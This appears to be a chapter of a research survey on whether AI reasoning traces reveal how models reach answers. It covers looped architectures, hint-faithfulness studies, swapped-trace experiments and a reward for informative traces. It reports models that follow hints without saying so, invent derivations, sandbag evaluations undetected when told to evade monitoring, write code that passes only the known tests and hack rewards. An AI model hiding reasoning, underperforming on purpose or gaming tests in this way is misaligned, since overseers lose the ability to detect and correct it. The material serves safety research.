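Looping became a public controversy on 1 September 2026, when *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra, which was released two days later. The report relied on an anonymous source. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied in a post that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4" (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). He did not deny that Astra uses recurrence.

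Depth here means how many operations can follow one another before the model has to write a token. In the earlier example, a 60-layer network had to write 1,000 tokens for a chain of about 60,000 operations. A network twice as deep would need about 500. Geiping and colleagues' 32 loops multiply their network's depth by 16.5, and the same increase in the example would reduce the 1,000 tokens to about 60. If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra still has to write out most long calculations. But the figure is relative to a model from 2023, so it doesn't show how much depth OpenAI has added since GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor.

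Safety researchers objected because developers read traces to catch models that deceive or exceed their instructions. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. In the same article, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out that traces had been one of the only ways to reconstruct how OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July. The article also describes others who were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, since competitors might copy the technique and add loops until the reasoning no longer appeared as text.

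Raschka considers the alarm exaggerated. He argues that repeating layers does not suppress the trace, and that a model that does more work per token may write less because it is more capable. A larger ordinary model has the same effect. This is a good reply to the claim that looping hides reasoning by design, but it does not answer the worry about precedent. Making an ordinary model deeper requires more weights and memory, whereas a looped model can go deeper with the weights it has.

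OpenAI found in its own tests that traces had become less useful for oversight. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, Astra can control what it writes in its trace better than GPT-5.6 Sol could and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text.

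The overview does not mention looping, and its comparison of Astra with Sol cannot show whether looping played a part, because the two models also differ in size, data and training. Astra can do much more than Sol without writing a trace. Extra depth would produce this difference, but a stronger model of any design would also do more without a trace. Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes" and told critics that OpenAI would share more about Astra's architecture later.

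### Measuring the effect in an open model

Inkling 2 Mini allows a more direct test. Thinking Machines released it with a research version that can run different numbers of loops, so researchers can change the depth without changing the weights. *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports how this version performed without a reasoning trace. Its time horizon, which expresses the difficulty of the tasks it can do by how long they take people, rose from 16 seconds with one pass to 37 seconds with three. On a test of serial reasoning, accuracy kept improving up to ten loops, twice as many as in training. Scores on tests of factual knowledge did not improve, as expected from the experiments with Ouro.

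With more loops, the model's traces became shorter but stayed legible, and it did not do better on tests of sabotage. The shorter traces support part of the safety researchers' argument, since some of the reasoning apparently moved out of the text. But a 37-second horizon is short, and the model still depends on writing its steps down for longer tasks.

The released version of Inkling 2 Mini runs three loops for every token. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, gave it the same overall score as Qwen3.8-27B. Inkling 2 Mini wrote about 38% more tokens per task, 152,000 against 110,000, but used about 2.8 times less computation and took 9 minutes instead of 38. It used less computation because it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its 26 billion parameters for each token, or 5.4 billion when repeated layers are counted each time, while Qwen3.8-27B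 uses all 27 billion. Looping adds computation to each token, but it may have let such a small active network reach the same score.

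## Does the trace show how the model reached its answer?

People often read a thinking trace as an account of how the model reached its answer. For *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought. It classified about 22% of them as basing a method or a safety argument on that interpretation.

Nothing in the training described so far guarantees that the trace shows how the model reached its answer. Suppose a question contains a clue that gives the answer away, and a model writes eight rollouts. Two follow the clue and mention it, two follow it but write an invented derivation, and four miss it and answer wrongly. The first four earn a reward of 1, so GRPO gives each of them an advantage of +1. The update therefore reinforces the invented derivations as much as the accurate reports. Supervised fine-tuning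 doesn't guarantee accurate traces either, because it trains a student model to write traces like its teacher's, whatever the student's own network computes.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) compares the trace to a network's activations. When the reward depends only on the answer, training shapes both only through their effect on the answer. This can make traces revealing, because the model loses no reward for writing something in its trace that would be penalised in its answer. But the reward also does not depend on whether the trace accurately reports how the model reached its answer.

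A trace can affect the answer without giving the real reasons for it. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote a derivation in which a cosine came to 0.8, which led to 4. Measurements inside the network showed that the model had worked backwards, choosing 0.8 because it would produce the hinted answer. In other cases, a written step has no effect. For example, a model may write that a triangle's hypotenuse is 16, then use the correct value of 13 without noting the change.

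### Editing the trace

Researchers test whether a trace affects the answer by changing the trace and checking whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They cut each trace off before the first sentence and after every sentence, and asked the model for an answer each time.

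The trace changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. Without a trace, the model already scored between 82% and 96% on the science questions, but only 28% on AQuA, where a trace raised its score to 43%.

In a second test, the researchers inserted a mistake into the trace and let the model continue. One problem was to find the share of a population that owns at least four televisions, given that 30% own at least one and 24% of those own at least four. The right answer is 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model calculated 6%, which was not one of the answer choices, and chose 4.67%. When they reworded traces without changing the meaning, accuracy stayed about the same, so the model was probably not storing useful information in the exact phrasing.

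Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models relied less on their traces on most tasks, but those traces were prompted and about four sentences long. The erasure experiments by He and colleagues showed that reasoning models do depend heavily on their traces in competition mathematics. Even there, much of a trace may not matter, since the experiments with Settle showed that the answer often stops changing long before the trace ends.

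### Planting a hint

To test whether a trace gives the real reasons for an answer, researchers need to know at least one of those reasons. They can create one by planting a hint in the question. If the hint changes the model's answer, an accurate trace should mention it.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, before there were reasoning models. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct choice was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position even when it was wrong, which lowered accuracy by as much as 36%. In their written reasoning, the models never mentioned the pattern and instead argued for the option they had picked.

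In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic led by Yanda Chen repeated the test on reasoning models, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Some hints were remarks such as "a Stanford professor indicates the answer is A", and others were false metadata containing the answer. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned it 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

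The researchers then tested whether more reinforcement learning would help. They trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard mathematics and programming problems, rewarding only right answers. In relative terms, the rates at first rose by 63% on MMLU and 41% on GPQA, then levelled off at 28% and 20%. In another experiment, they rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. It learned to choose these answers more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings it mentioned the hint in under 2% of its traces.

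Newer measurements are higher. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Young used two methods to decide whether a trace acknowledged the hint. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace relied on it. The second accepted any trace with a telling phrase, such as "the professor said", and sent the rest to a panel of three other models:

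| Model | Claude's judgment | Phrases and panel |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |
| All 12 models | 69.7% | 82.6% |

DeepSeek-R1's rate is nearly twice what Anthropic found. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, that the hosted model may have changed and that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. The choice of method alone changes Qwen3.5-27B's rate by 30 points, so we can learn little about a model from a single percentage unless the hints and the judge are the same. Rates also varied widely between hints. With Claude as the judge, models acknowledged 79.4% of hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of hints that claimed the model had chosen the same answer in an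 earlier conversation. Model size hardly predicted how often models acknowledged hints.

A rougher keyword count found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. So even an incomplete trace can reveal much more than the answer does.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects that a trace that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false, since no short text can list everything that influenced a network. Zaman and Srivastava took traces from small models that had followed a hint without mentioning it and replaced each trace with three dots. In many settings the answer changed in over 20% of cases, and in one it changed in 60%, so some of the hint's influence had passed through traces that never mentioned it. They also sampled more traces, and when the hint came from a professor, Gemma 3 4B mentioned it in at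 least one of 16 traces nearly 90% of the time. For hints in metadata, extra samples made little difference.

A trace can omit something and still be relevant, as the objection says. But the test with dots only checks whether the trace affected the answer, so a derivation invented to reach a hinted answer would pass. Someone checking a decision also usually has only one trace to read, not 16.

### Traces from the wrong problem

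The meaning of ordinary prose is hard to check automatically, so in *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models on traces that a program can verify. The models had to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. The traces came from A\*, a search algorithm that repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance remaining. Each line of a trace records a cell that the algorithm adds to its list of cells to explore or finishes exploring.

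The researchers trained one model on mazes with correct traces and solutions, and another on the same mazes and solutions with the traces swapped between problems. Every swapped trace describes a search through some other maze. They started from random weights, with about 380 million parameters and 500,000 examples. In an appendix, they repeated the experiment by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, on 50,000 examples with the traces in ordinary language:

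| Training examples | Small model, familiar mazes | Small model, new kind of maze | Qwen3-8B, familiar mazes | Qwen3-8B, new kind of maze |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 54.0% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Swapped traces | 83.3% | 52.6% | 98.0% | 76.6% |

Training on irrelevant traces helped the small models as much as training on correct ones. The model trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze it was given, yet it solved most of the mazes. The extra tokens may have let the network do more computation, as filler tokens can, but the experiment doesn't establish why they helped.

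Reinforcement learning did not reliably improve the traces. After GRPO with a reward for correct solutions, a model trained on correct traces for a more open kind of maze raised its solution accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct solutions that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the model in the table, that share stayed at about 98% on familiar mazes, so rewarding only the answer can lower the share but does not always do so.

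These results carry over only partly to large reasoning models. Valmeekam and colleagues describe the Qwen3-8B results as largely consistent with the others, but swapped traces gave that model no advantage over solutions alone, while correct traces added 21 points on the new kind of maze. Li, Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a larger pretrained model on steps from the wrong mathematics problems made it less accurate. "Beyond Semantics" proves that a trace can raise accuracy without describing the computation, but not that this is usually the case in large models.

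### When the model needs the trace

The hint experiments used questions that models can often answer without a trace, and following a hint such as "the answer is C" takes no intermediate steps. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of its study. On a harder task, a model may have to write out its real reasoning to reach an answer.

This argument from necessity depends on the limit on serial computation described earlier. Korbak and colleagues call the trace a form of working memory, and argue that any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps must pass through it. They add that people can usually understand the trace, because pretraining teaches models to use words much as people do. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, by the independent evaluator METR, similarly treats the trace more as a scratchpad the model uses than as a story about its reasoning.

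Dhoot tested the argument on 11 models from six families, repeating an earlier experiment on Google's Gemini models. The models followed simple hints without mentioning them far more often than chance. When using the hint required a computation, they followed it without mentioning it at close to the baseline rate. This supports the argument across developers, although hints in test questions are artificial.

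If a model needs its trace to solve a task, some of the information it uses must be in the trace, but other reasoning may stay inside the network. The information in the trace may also be hard to read. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that traces carry the state of a computation from one step to the next, and that their meaning as English is a poor guide to that role. Fewer tasks need a trace as better training or recurrent depth lets models do more without one.

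Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, still think it is worth keeping traces informative. Models that exploit flaws in a reward have often written in their traces that they are doing so, with phrases such as "Let's hack", and reading traces has revealed misbehaviour that was harder to spot from actions alone. The researchers ask developers to measure how informative traces are, publish the results and consider them when choosing training methods and architectures. Several methods described earlier could make traces less informative, including length penalties, process rewards and very long training on final answers, which may let the text drift away from readable English.

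They do not think the property should always be protected, since the improvement in a model's behaviour from rewarding better reasoning steps might outweigh the loss in how useful its traces are. Valmeekam and colleagues are more sceptical, and recommend that safety-critical systems have a third party verify the model's solutions instead of relying on traces.

### Rewarding informative traces

Developers could also train for informative traces directly. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a trace for how much it reveals about the output that follows. For each question, the model writes $n$ rollouts, each with a trace and an output. The software then computes how probable each output would be after every trace in the group. Write $P_{ik}$ for the probability of output $i$ after trace $k$, and $m_i$ for the output's length in tokens. The reward for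 rollout $i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{m_i}\,\log\frac{P_{ii}}{\text{mean}(P_{i1},\dots,P_{in})}$$ Suppose there are four rollouts, and a one-token output has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of the others. The average is 0.3, so the reward is $\log(0.9/0.3)$, or 1.10. If the output has a probability of 0.9 after all four traces, the reward is zero, because this trace reveals nothing about the output that the others do not.

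The average of this reward estimates the mutual information between trace and output, given the question. Computing the reward requires no answer key or judge. The method caps the highest rewards in each group, so training concentrates on the least informative traces. A separate constraint keeps the output that follows a given trace close to what the original model would have written. Without this constraint, the model could raise its reward by giving familiar words new meanings.

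In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues first trained GPT-OSS-120B with a length penalty. GPT-5.6 Luna rated the traces from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, meaning whether they contained all the reasoning needed to reach the output, two measures from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). On GPQA Diamond, the combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48. Training with the new reward then recovered part of the loss and kept most of the savings in tokens:

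| Benchmark | Loss recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPQA Diamond | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME | 23.6% | 72.5% |

A length penalty can therefore remove text that a reader needs but the model does not. In this experiment, rewarding longer traces was competitive with the new method, so much of the recovery may come from length. Length does not explain the results of the other tests. On three safety benchmarks, the new reward made traces shorter but also made it easier for another model to predict from a partial trace whether the response would be safe. Removing answers that the model had copied into its traces hardly changed the results.

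The training also made some traces match the model's behavior more closely. Before it, one programming model often described a general solution in its trace and then wrote code that worked only for the known tests. Afterwards, its traces more often described the program it wrote, and cutting them short had a larger effect on the outcome. On the safety benchmarks, the effect of cutting traces short did not increase.

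A trace can earn the reward without giving the model's real reasons. If only some rollouts follow a planted hint to answer C, a trace that argues for C with invented reasons predicts the output as well as one that mentions the hint, and can earn as much. Anwar and colleagues also leave open whether the gains would last through further training. Extending the method to agents would take a lot of computation, because the software would have to sample and score alternative continuations over many steps.
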